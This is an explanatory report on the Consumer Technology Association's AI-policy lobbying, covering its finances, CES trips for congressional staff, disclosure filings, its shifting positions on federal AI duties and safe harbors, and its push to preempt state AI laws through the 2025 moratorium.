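# The Consumer Technology Association and its lobbying on AI policy

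## What the CTA is and how it reaches Congress

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is the main trade group of the US consumer technology industry. It owns CES, the electronics show held in Las Vegas every January, and lobbies governments for its member companies. It began in 1924 as the Radio Manufacturers Association and took its present name in 2015. For most of its history, it lobbied Washington on tariffs, radio spectrum, patents and product rules. AI has become a higher priority in recent years, and CTA now wants Congress to pass a single set of national AI rules that would override state AI laws.

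Lawyers call this preemption. Federal law displaces state or local law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states outright from legislating on a subject. CTA also writes voluntary consensus standards, which are technical documents that interested parties agree on and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Several of these standards concern AI in health care. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published comparable federal guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023. It describes how an organization can map, measure, manage and govern the risks of its AI systems.

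### Members, money and leadership

CTA says it has more than 1,200 member companies, about 80 percent of them small or mid-sized. The World Economic Forum's *Consumer Technology Association (CTA)*, which seems to be an older profile, puts the membership at more than 2,200 and describes the 80 percent as small businesses and start-ups. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are also members, so CTA can speak in Washington for both start-ups and some of the world's largest AI developers. Members have a limited say in who runs the group. According to Civic Intelligence's *Consumer Technology Association*, a digest of CTA's 2023 tax return, a nominating committee draws up a slate for the executive board, and regular members vote for it, vote against it or abstain.

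Most of the CTA's money comes from CES, its annual trade show. ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*, a page of data from the group's tax returns, lists revenue of $115.4 million for 2023, with no donations. Of that, $103.2 million (89 percent) was "program services" income, meaning what an organization earns from its activities. This category includes both CES revenue and members' dues. When CES went online in January 2021, program income fell from $127.4 million in 2020 to $18.3 million in 2021, including whatever the online show earned. Unless many members stopped paying that year, dues probably bring in well under $20 million in a normal year.

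The show has since recovered. Revenue reached $153.8 million in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence, and CTA finished that year with a surplus of $42.1 million and net assets of $293.9 million. CTA also spends much of the money on CES. Its five highest-paid contractors in 2023 were all Las Vegas venues or suppliers for the show, and they received $21.7 million in total. CTA puts the profits back into its services for the industry, as the World Economic Forum notes, and policy advocacy is one of those services. Companies that rent floor space at CES therefore help pay for lobbying, even if they don't belong to CTA.

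Lobbying is a small part of CTA's budget. On its 2023 tax return, CTA reported $4.03 million in lobbying and political costs, about 4 percent of its expenses. It also made small grants that year to policy organizations with quite different politics, including $40,000 to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, $25,000 to Americans for Tax Reform, and $15,000 to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors deregulation. The return lists all of these grants as general support, and grants this small are weak evidence of anything beyond friendly relations.

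Gary Shapiro ran the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) from 1991 until this year. On February 10, 2026, CTA announced that Kinsey Fabrizio would succeed Shapiro as president and CEO, and Fabrizio took over on May 1. Fabrizio had been the senior vice president in charge of CES and membership, which bring in nearly all of CTA's income. Shapiro, whose total pay was $3.9 million in 2023, stayed on as executive chair.

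### Trips to CES

CES also brings lawmakers and their staff to the industry. In December 2024, the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism at the University of Maryland published an analysis of a decade of travel by House members and their staff. Its reporters built a database of about 17,000 trips from House travel disclosures, counting each traveler's trip separately. They connected travel sponsors with lobbyists using nonprofit tax records, lobbying registrations and data from the tracking services OpenSecrets and LegiStorm. They left out the Senate, whose disclosure forms do not give sponsors and destinations in a form that is easy to analyze.

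CES was the top technology-related destination, and CTA was the leading sponsor of travel to it. From 2012 to 2023, CTA paid for about 400 trips by House staffers and about 34 by representatives, roughly one in forty of all the trips in the database. In 2023 it spent almost $90,000 to bring at least 45 House travelers, or about $2,000 each. In 2024 it sponsored at least 42 House staffers, 21 of whom worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles both privacy and AI bills, or for one of its members. The trips cost less than a tenth of one percent of CTA's annual expenses.

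The trips are legal. After the lobbyist Jack Abramoff was convicted in 2006 of using lavish travel and gifts to influence lawmakers, Congress passed a law in 2007 that bars lobbyists from accompanying the travelers on such trips and from having more than minimal involvement in planning them. Under a narrow exception, an organization that lobbies may sponsor one day of programming related to the traveler's duties, and may pay for two nights' lodging if the destination is far enough from the Capitol to require it. CTA designs its trips to fit this exception, providing transport, meals, two nights in a luxury hotel and a day of panels.

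CTA declined the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's interview requests, but Shapiro replied in writing that the 2007 law is "extremely restrictive" and limits what lawmakers can learn about new technology. His argument has some merit, since members of Congress legislate on products they may never have handled, but CTA chooses who teaches them. A former Republican committee staffer who had been to CES several times told the reporters that the sponsor fills the panels with people its members want there, and that nobody involved is trying to arrange a balanced discussion. Other former staffers asked why talking to a lobbyist in Las Vegas should attract more suspicion than talking to one in Washington. The reporters approached more than 75 former staffers and five representatives, but only six staffers agreed to talk, all anonymously, so their remarks illustrate the practice without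 showing how common either view is.

On the panels at the January 2024 show, for example, Danyelle Solomon, a Microsoft lobbyist who directs the company's US AI policy, told an audience including congressional staff that the country needed a federal privacy law. Tim Kurth, chief counsel of a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, also spoke, arguing that Congress should pass a privacy law before legislating on AI. Three months later, Kurth's boss, committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and Senate Commerce chair Maria Cantwell published a draft privacy bill that would have preempted state privacy laws, as CTA had long asked.

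Congress was working on a federal privacy bill well before the 2024 show. CTA's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2022 lists one, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The trips and panels seem to have helped CTA maintain relationships in Congress more than they prompted a bill. CTA paid for Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to attend the show in 2022, where he gave opening remarks on a cybersecurity panel. In April 2024, at a small version of the show that CTA puts on at its Capitol Hill row house, Catherine Pugh, a CTA director of digital health, told Obernolte that CTA was excited about "all your work on AI." By then he had joined the subcommittee considering the privacy draft.

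In December 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) was still advertising White House technology advisers, senators and agency leaders as speakers for its policy program at CES 2026. Officials can attend at public expense, so their presence doesn't show that CTA paid for their travel.

### Lobbying budgets and campaign money

According to OpenSecrets, CTA reported $3.92 million of federal lobbying in 2023 and $4.98 million in 2024. The 2023 figure is close to the $4.03 million on CTA's tax return. For the third quarter of 2022, CTA reported $750,000 (Consumer Technology Association, 2022). It used the tax code's definition of lobbying, which also covers attempts to influence state legislatures, so totals calculated this way are not purely federal.

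CTA spent $2.17 million, more than half of the 2023 total, on outside lobbying fees. The S-3 Group began working for CTA in April 2023, according to U.S. Senate records, and Congress.wiki's *Consumer Technology Association* reports about $200,000 across four of the firm's filings, with consumer and children's privacy among the subjects. In the first quarter of 2024, according to ProPublica, West Front Strategies earned $40,000 from CTA and H&M Strategies earned $30,000 for work that included the liability of websites for what their users post. U.S. Senate records show that Mercury Public Affairs started in November 2024 and Ridgeline Advocacy Group on April 1, 2026. CTA's own total should already include these firms' fees, so adding them would count the money twice.

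One firm, McDermottPlus, explicitly represented CTA on AI, along with digital health, from 2024 until August 31, 2026 (Legis1, 2026), and has since closed. It reported $30,000 from CTA for its last quarter and $0 for every quarter before that. A lobbying firm that earns less than $5,000 from a client in a quarter does not have to report the amount, so the zeros may represent small payments.

CTA is a mid-sized spender compared with the companies that build AI systems. It spent an average of about $1.25 million a quarter on lobbying in 2024. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, a record for the company, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the two companies' combined spending at $3.17 million, which leaves $1.2 million for OpenAI. CTA, which has hundreds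 of members and lobbies on many issues, therefore spent about as much per quarter in 2024 as OpenAI did by itself in that quarter. CTA's 2024 average was well above the second-quarter 2026 spending of two other technology trade groups, TechNet ($440,000) and NetChoice ($60,000).

The technology industry as a whole spends far more on lobbying than CTA does. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026) puts spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for January to June 2026, about 10 percent more than a year earlier. That is over eight times what CTA spent in all of 2024. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* records Meta as the largest spender among the major technology companies in 2025. Meta is also a CTA member, so the trade group's lobbying is in addition to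 what its biggest members do themselves.

CTA also tries to reach Congress through campaign money, on a smaller scale. Its political action committee, or PAC, collects voluntary contributions and passes them to candidates and parties. The PAC took in about $424,000 over 2023 and 2024 and spent about $561,000, drawing on its savings for the difference, according to the monthly filings in ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association Pac*. CTA spent roughly sixteen times as much on lobbying in those two years. ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to Consumer Technology Association Pac in the 2024 cycle* lists contributions of $5,000 each in 2024 from the PACs of Lowe's, Best Buy, Dell and Walmart. Three of those four companies are retailers, and much of CTA's membership likewise sells devices and does not build AI models. In January 2025, the first month of the next election cycle, the PAC spent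 another $16,000, according to ProPublica.

### What a lobbying report can tell

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires an organization like CTA to report every quarter what it lobbied about, which chambers and agencies it contacted, and who did the lobbying. It must also estimate its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, but only as a single total, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money goes to lobbying on AI.

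The Consumer Technology Association's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, which CTA signed on July 20, lists lobbying under 14 issue codes. Four of them mention AI by name: consumer safety, the computer industry, health, and labor and antitrust. CTA also lists the Great American AI Act, a federal AI bill, under the computer industry code. The self-driving car bill under transportation and the Chip Security Act, which appears under three codes, also bear on AI. Other subjects in the report include tariffs, the 900 MHz radio band, lithium-ion batteries, AM radio in cars, toxic chemicals, hearing aids for veterans and digital assets. The same people often cover several of these subjects. Michael Petricone, who heads government affairs, is listed as a lobbyist under 11 of the 14 codes, on subjects from energy labels to immigration.

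Older reports show that AI has spread through CTA's work. The report for the third quarter of 2022, which also had 14 codes, mentioned "artificial intelligence" once, in an entry shared with virtual and augmented reality. In the Consumer Technology Association's *Lobbying Report* (2025), for the first quarter of 2025, the phrase appeared under three codes. Mentions are a poor measure of effort, though, because one phone call and three months of meetings can produce the same line. Larger counts have the same problem. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, finds that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles in 2025, but a single mention was enough to include someone.

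The AI entries in the Consumer Technology Association's *Lobbying Report* (2025) of October 20, 2025 list lobbyists including Pat Pelletier, a former chief of staff to a Republican congressman, and Samuel Negatu, who was legislative director for a Democratic congressman and later worked for the US Trade Representative. The 2026 report lists only one lobbyist on health AI, Pugh, the digital health director who had walked Obernolte up the sidewalk two years earlier.

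CTA also does not have to disclose which side it took. The 2026 report shows that CTA lobbied on the Great American AI Act, but not whether it wanted the bill passed, amended or dropped. The October 2025 report is unusual in stating a position. CTA wrote under two codes that it had lobbied in "support of proposed AI moratorium," the plan in that year's budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate had struck the plan on July 1, the first day of the quarter the report covers, so CTA may have carried the line over from its previous filing.

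## What the CTA has asked for since 2023

CTA's lobbying reports rarely show which side it took on a bill, but its letters and filings do. In *Comments on RFI* (2021), written while NIST was planning its AI Risk Management Framework, CTA agreed that the guidance should be voluntary and adaptable. In 2023, it proposed a federal AI law with binding duties. By late 2025, it was asking the White House mostly to remove rules, and also to call for a halt to state AI laws.

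### The 2023 Framework

CTA announced its National AI Policy and Regulatory Framework on September 13, 2023, in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards*, though its later letters date the document to October. The Framework, which CTA summarized in *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, calls for an act of Congress. The law would require developers (companies that build AI systems) and deployers (companies that use them) to adopt risk-management procedures modeled on the AI RMF. Companies with "high-risk" systems would have extra duties. The law would also preempt all state and local regulation of AI.

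The reach of these proposals depends on how "high risk" is defined. In a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy on September 22, 2023, the Consumer Technology Association wrote that governance duties should apply only to high-risk systems whose decisions are "based solely on automated processing." The decisions would also need to have serious legal or similar effects on people, or affect their health and safety. CTA's examples were access to credit, education, housing, health care, food and water.

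Because of the word "solely", a bank whose software rejects loan applications by itself would have duties under this definition, but a bank whose loan officer signs off on each rejection might have none, even if the officer almost never overrules the software. The letter is also narrower than CTA's summary, in which all developers and deployers adopt risk procedures and those with high-risk systems do more, so it is unclear whether a company with a low-risk product would have had any duty.

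CTA described some of the duties in *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024). It said a developer should tell deployers whether it has tested a system, as far as possible, for accuracy, robustness and unintended bias. "Implementers," CTA's name for end users who build a system's outputs into their own work, would also have to reduce risks in high-risk uses. CTA accepted that high-risk systems should be red-teamed before release, meaning that testers try to make them fail or misbehave. It was more wary of audits, which it conceded can reduce harmful bias. It wanted companies to be free to assess themselves and keep the results private, partly because competitors could exploit published results.

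In return, companies that follow a recognized standard would get legal protection, known as a safe harbor. *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association* (2023) explained this part of the Framework to the AI Insight Forum on privacy and liability, which Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer convened that November. A company could qualify by hiring an outside certifier or by certifying itself.

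### Support for a bill with duties

The best evidence that CTA would accept binding rules is its support for S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. John Thune, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on November 15, 2023. It went well beyond voluntary guidance. It covered "high-impact" systems, those designed to make decisions about people's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance in a way that puts their safety or constitutional rights at significant risk.

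Before using such a system, and every year afterward, a deployer would have to send the Secretary of Commerce a report on the system's design and safety plans, including how the company had tested and would monitor it. A deployer that still had not filed 15 days after a warning could face enforcement action. The bill also covered risk assessments and certification for "critical-impact" systems in areas such as criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Many commercial products would probably have escaped these duties, because the bill defined "significant risk" as a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm.

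On July 31, 2024, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote to Senate Commerce Committee leaders Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz to support the bill, which the committee was about to consider. CTA praised the bill for reserving heavier requirements for high-risk uses and said lower-risk uses should have only a "light-touch baseline" of voluntary practices. It also asked Congress not to regulate "underlying models, algorithms, or technical inputs." Rules on models would bind the companies that train general-purpose systems, however customers use them. CTA's approach would therefore spare the large AI developers among its members some duties and leave more to customers, such as lenders and hospitals.

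CTA wanted the bill to include safe harbors and preemption of state rules. The version Thune introduced had no section on either. CTA called preemption "vital" and urged the committee to include it in any final AI package. The bill never became law, so CTA did not have to decide whether to accept the reporting duties without preemption.

### The turn in 2025

On March 14, 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) responded to the Trump White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It called President Biden's executive order on AI "misguided" and said the government should consider new regulations only when "absolutely necessary" and after a cost-benefit analysis. But it asked the administration to adopt the principles of the CTA's 2023 Framework, with attention to high-risk systems and to the size and age of the companies involved. It said businesses already under rules for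 their sector, such as banks and carmakers, should be exempt from new duties.

In the same filing, CTA made an exception to its opposition to regulating models. It supported "narrowly tailored requirements" for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, if they reach certain capabilities related to national security. CTA did not say what the requirements should be.

On October 27, 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) answered another request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), this time for views on regulatory reform. The 22-page filing covers topics from trade and data centers to warning lights on trucks. By then, little of CTA's 2023 offer remained. The filing did not mention the Framework or ask for a general duty on developers or deployers to manage AI risks.

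CTA asked the Trump administration to "formally dissolve or sunset" the voluntary commitments on AI safety that the Biden White House had obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, saying their status had become ambiguous. In February 2024, CTA had cited the same commitments to NIST as a sign that companies were already dealing with the risks of AI-generated content. The commitments were no more binding than before, but the change of administration had made them less useful as an argument against regulation.

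CTA's position on testing also shifted, though less clearly. In 2024 it told NIST that companies should test high-risk systems themselves. In March 2025 it asked the administration to oppose foreign rules that require companies to test AI models before release, and in October it said any mandatory testing should take place in a company's home country. These later positions don't contradict what CTA told NIST, but it no longer raised that point.

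The October filing also shows that CTA opposed the Chip Security Act as drafted, which its lobbying reports list without a position. The bill would require chipmakers to build location verification into their AI chips. CTA argued that no workable method exists and that foreign customers would fear surveillance. It wanted NIST to study the idea first and companies to have at least two years to comply.

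### Preemption before federal rules

CTA has wanted federal law to override state AI laws since the 2023 Framework. In *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2024), Shapiro asked Congress for "preemptive national rules," pointing to hundreds of state bills. That July, CTA told the Senate that preemption should be "the primary method of AI governance." Until then, CTA had asked for preemption and federal rules together. Under the Framework, states would lose their power over AI when Congress passed a law to replace state rules.

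Under a moratorium, by contrast, Congress can stop states from enforcing their AI laws without passing any rules of its own. CTA backed the proposed ten-year ban in June 2025, and in October it asked OSTP to "formally call for a moratorium on state AI laws." Under the Framework, someone whom an automated system had turned down for an apartment would have lost any protection in state AI law but gained some in federal law. Under a moratorium alone, that person would lose the state protection first and might never get a federal one.

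In *CTA Focused on Advancing Pro-innovation AI Policy* (2025), published four weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, CTA still called for both a pause in state bills and a national AI policy. It also said that its Framework had helped inform the debate on "national guardrails." In October it again asked for federal laws that would preempt state ones, but it described its target more narrowly, as state laws that put "conflicting and overburdensome obligations" on AI development. But a pause would give companies much of what they wanted from a federal law, so they would have less reason to push for one.

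### Revising the AI RMF and relying on it

CTA asked OSTP in October 2025 to revise the AI RMF to match the Trump administration's priorities. It called the revision urgent because state bills increasingly cite the framework as a "de-facto baseline and regulatory anchor." In the same filing, it said companies that follow the AI RMF should get a safe harbor. CTA thus objected to states using the AI RMF to impose legal duties, but wanted the federal government to use it to grant legal protection. CTA's own Framework had called on all companies developing AI to adopt the AI RMF.

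The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted to change the AI RMF and gain protection through it before the Trump administration set its AI policy. In a June 2023 letter to Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, CTA reported that every member that responded to its survey thought the framework needed improvements or revisions, and that only a few found it easy to apply. CTA also wrote that "an express safe harbor" could help companies develop and deploy AI.

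In 2023 members wanted revisions that offered practical help, such as case studies, a clearer intended audience and better ways to measure risks. In 2025 CTA instead wanted the text to reflect a president's priorities, and did not list the passages it would change.

The requests are compatible and would be quite powerful together. If a state law requires companies to follow the AI RMF, federal officials can change what the law requires in practice by rewriting the framework, without a vote in the state legislature. If a safe harbor also depends on the AI RMF, a less strict version makes the protection easier to get. Companies could also lose from this. S. 3312 directed companies to consider the "most recent version" of the framework, and under a safe harbor written that way, each new administration could change what a company must do to keep its protection.

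### What a safe harbor would change

Suppose a company with ten employees sells software that scores rental applicants, and a landlord lets it reject people automatically. Housing is on CTA's list of high-risk decisions. A rejected applicant sues the company, claiming the software discriminates by race. Without a safe harbor, the applicant's lawyers can demand test results and internal emails, both sides hire experts, and the court decides whether the company took enough care. The company could show it had followed the AI RMF, but only as evidence of good faith, which is how CTA described the framework's legal value in June 2023. Even a company with a good defense might settle because it cannot afford the trial.

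How much a safe harbor would help depends on how Congress writes it. CTA pointed to two state models in its March 2025 filing. One was Colorado's AI Act. As *AI Legislative and Regulatory Efforts Pick Up Steam* describes the law, developers and deployers of high-risk systems must take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Compliance with the AI RMF counts toward an affirmative defense, so the rental software company would still have to go to court and prove that it had followed the framework. The other model, a Virginia bill then on the governor's desk, would have presumed that a system conforming to the AI RMF complied with the law. The applicant would then have had to show that it did not. (CTA listed both among the state measures that it wanted federal law to make unnecessary.)

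In October CTA went further and said that companies that align with the AI RMF and with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework "should be deemed compliant for AI governance purposes." Under such a rule, a judge could dismiss a claim that a company had managed its risks badly, perhaps before the expensive stages of the case.

This would benefit a small developer, but it is unclear what the company would have to do to earn it. The AI RMF has no pass mark. CTA has praised it for this, telling NIST in 2024 that organizations can use "all, or part" of it. If a company can also certify itself, as the Framework and the March filing would allow, the applicant could lose because of a document the defendant wrote about its own conduct. Certification by an outsider would be better evidence. CTA would also accept ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and its own standards might one day serve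 the same purpose. But outside certification costs money, and CTA says it most wants to help small companies.

It is also unclear which lawsuits the safe harbor would stop. In its 2024 letter on S. 3312, CTA said that existing anti-discrimination laws should cover harm from machines as well as people. If the applicant can still sue under those laws, the safe harbor protects the developer only from AI-specific claims. But in October 2025 CTA asked for safe harbors or affirmative defenses in "AI liability frameworks," a term that could cover much more than AI-specific claims.

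### From defending liability law to narrowing it

In November 2023, Shapiro told the Insight Forum that product liability law was "well-suited" to questions about AI because courts had handled one new technology after another. In October 2025, CTA told OSTP that existing liability doctrines "have not kept pace." The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Shapiro had also said that lawmakers should routinely update product liability law.

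CTA's legal goals changed much less. In 2023 Shapiro urged Congress to protect AI companies from "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits," and cited two laws from the 1990s that shield online platforms from some defamation and copyright claims. The forum was about liability, and senators might have responded to it by creating new grounds for suing AI companies, so praising existing law was a way to argue against that. Two years later CTA had a friendlier audience and could ask for less liability than companies already had.

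CTA proposed that a company be liable only when harm is "clearly linked" to its actions and to foreseeable risks within its control. In the rental case, the developer could blame the landlord for setting the cutoff score too high, and the landlord could blame the software. An applicant who doesn't know how either business operates might be unable to link the harm clearly to one of them. CTA is right that responsibility is hard to divide when several companies shape a decision, and clearer duties for each would help. But its test puts much of the burden of that uncertainty on the injured person. Product liability is mostly state law, so a national test would require Congress to override state courts as well as state legislatures.

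CTA also wanted to limit enforcement in other ways. It had asked for a preemptive federal privacy law for years, and in *2025 CTA Innovation Agenda* it added that the law should not encourage frivolous lawsuits. In October it explicitly opposed any private right of action, so people could not sue under the law themselves. Enforcement would then depend on government bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Yet CTA also wanted the FTC to concentrate on intentional misuse and deception, and supported a review of the agency's past orders, including those against companies the FTC had accused of selling sensitive location data.

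### Retreat or constant aim

One reading of this record is that CTA retreated from federal duties once it no longer expected Congress to impose them. It supported mandatory reports in 2024, and in October 2025 it wanted even voluntary commitments removed. The two White House requests explain part of the change. The one CTA answered in October was about regulatory reform, so a list of rules to remove was a natural reply. But the one it answered in March was much broader, and CTA still put new regulation last.

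The other reading is that CTA changed its tactics but not its aim. The June 2023 letter supports this view. In it, three months before announcing the Framework, CTA warned senators against "undue regulatory interference" and noted that Schumer had come out in favor of AI legislation. Congress seemed likely to act anyway, so CTA may have offered the duties in the Framework in exchange for preemption and a safe harbor.

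The second reading fits more of the evidence. CTA asked for preemption and legal protection under both administrations, but its support for duties was stronger when Congress was more likely to pass some. Whatever the motive, CTA did retreat from supporting duties, which matters to anyone who wants federal AI rules. It would probably still accept modest duties in exchange for preemption. In CTA's latest statement, on June 4, 2026, Fabrizio welcomed a draft AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and called a national framework that avoids a patchwork of state laws "a key goal," but the statement did not specify which duties, if any, the framework should contain.

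## The campaign to override state AI laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have given CTA much of the preemption it had sought since 2023, without the federal duties in CTA's Framework.

### The moratorium

Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, traces the proposed ban through its versions. Alvarez wrote for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposed the ban. The House version applied nationwide and had a narrow exemption for criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz's first Senate version was nearly identical but dropped the exemption. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband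 grants. States that kept enforcing their AI laws could then lose grant money, and Alvarez thinks the threat probably covered the entire $42.5 billion program.

The wording varied, but every version would have stopped states from regulating AI through new or existing laws. States could have kept laws that "facilitate" AI.

In a June 24 letter, a week before the Senate voted, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) urged Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer to keep the moratorium. The letter, which Shapiro signed, contains nearly all the arguments CTA has used since.

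### Start-ups and the patchwork

CTA's main argument was that compliance costs would overwhelm start-ups before they reached the market. It wrote that states and localities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, many of them contradictory. The argument has some merit, because a legal review can cost a company with ten employees as much as one with ten thousand, which takes a far larger share of the small company's budget.

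But most bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group that favors preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about one in nine, or fewer than three new laws per state on average. Many companies can also ignore some of those laws. A company that sells scheduling software, for example, would spend nothing to comply with a ban on political deepfakes before an election.

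Laws can also differ without conflicting. CTA's letter does not name any state AI law, let alone two that a company cannot obey at once. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a better example of a conflict at a debate on December 1, 2026. He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

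Nobody in the industry seems to have measured the cost of complying with state AI laws. CTA's letter gives no figure. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and it doesn't show what any company spends on compliance. In its 2026 survey of state laws, CCIA warns only that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs" (summarized in Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

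Some of the strictest state laws largely spare small companies. California's SB 53 targets large developers of AI models, and a 2026 Illinois measure requires outside audits only of certain large developers of frontier models. A start-up with ten employees that sells rental-scoring software would have no obligations under either. Laws like Colorado's, which cover automated decisions about people, are a bigger concern for it, and CTA's argument is strongest against those laws.

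State laws may also be less chaotic than CTA says. If many of them build on the AI RMF, as the Consumer Technology Association (2025) itself complained, they should become more alike. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the few states that have acted are in effect setting national standards.

### Technology-neutral laws

CTA told the senators that states could still protect consumers under the moratorium as long as their laws were technology-neutral, regulating deception, discrimination or safety risks "without singling out AI systems."

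This was partly right. A rental applicant could probably still have sued under an ordinary housing discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a program makes the decision. But a state could not have required the landlord to tell applicants that software had scored them. Alvarez lists other laws at risk, including bans in Minnesota and Texas on political deepfakes close to an election. The Senate version had no exemption for criminal laws, so it might also have put at risk a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

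The ban might have blocked even neutral laws. Alvarez argues that its definition of an "automated decision system" was broad enough to include almost any computational tool, and that private companies could have sued to enforce the ban. A late version exempted some laws, but critics said it would still have blocked any that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press). Courts would have had to decide what counted as such a burden, perhaps one state law at a time.

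### The internet precedent and China

CTA also compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of the 1990s, which it said had helped the internet grow. Alvarez replies that the act only stopped states from taxing internet access, with clear definitions and an end date, and left them free to regulate what companies did online. The moratorium would have covered hiring, health care, housing and elections. The act is a precedent for Congress temporarily limiting state power over a new technology, but it is a poor guide to what happens when states lose power over so many subjects.

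CTA's last argument was that a patchwork of state laws would help China, which has "unified national investment and a centralized AI strategy." The letter cites no evidence that state laws have slowed American AI companies, and neither does Fabrizio (2025). *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio* discusses at length what the United States would lose if China led in AI, but not how state laws would bring that about. Its closest evidence is from Europe, where "early reports" show companies holding back consumer features because of the EU's AI Act. That may well be true, but the AI Act covers far more than most state AI laws, and delaying a feature is much less serious than losing a technological race.

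### The 99 to 1 vote

Both Republicans and Democrats opposed the moratorium. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Democrat Maria Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress as opponents. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability."

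Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It cut the ban to five years and was meant to protect child safety laws and a Tennessee law that stops AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on July 1, 2025.

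The margin makes the moratorium look more unpopular than it was. Cruz voted to remove it too, after the compromise collapsed, and Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against removing it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said it had looked as if it might survive only hours before the vote. Alvarez, also an opponent, blames the defeat on bad drafting and the budget rules, and doesn't think nearly every senator opposes the idea of a moratorium.

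CTA also kept pursuing the moratorium. On September 17, Fabrizio told a House oversight subcommittee that CTA "strongly urges" Congress to adopt a ten-year moratorium, the length originally proposed, although the compromise had offered five years. Fabrizio said the pause would give Congress time to write a national framework.

### The defense bill and the attorneys general

In November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense authorization bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were again seeking support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Outside the budget process, a bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the plan depended on Democrats, and it failed.

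On November 25, the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The signers included officials from Mississippi, Tennessee and Utah as well as California and New York. They argued that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress, and cited state laws against AI-generated explicit images, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents. They accepted that Congress should regulate AI, but wanted it to work with the states rather than ban their laws.

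Supporters of state AI laws argue that Congress is too slow, and this is hard to answer because Congress had passed neither a general AI law nor a general privacy law. CTA replies that states are moving too fast and that their laws will be hard to undo if Congress does act. Alvarez thinks the industry is partly to blame for the delay, since companies that complain about the patchwork of state laws have often been the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have preempted those laws. CTA, however, has long asked for a federal privacy law that would preempt them.

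### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. The order did not itself overturn any state law. The task force would have to persuade judges to do that, and a state could keep its law if it was willing to lose the funds.

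In the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), Shapiro said the order would give innovators "breathing room" and lawmakers time to write a national policy. He also said states were considering more than 1,200 "conflicting" bills and had passed over 100 in 2025.

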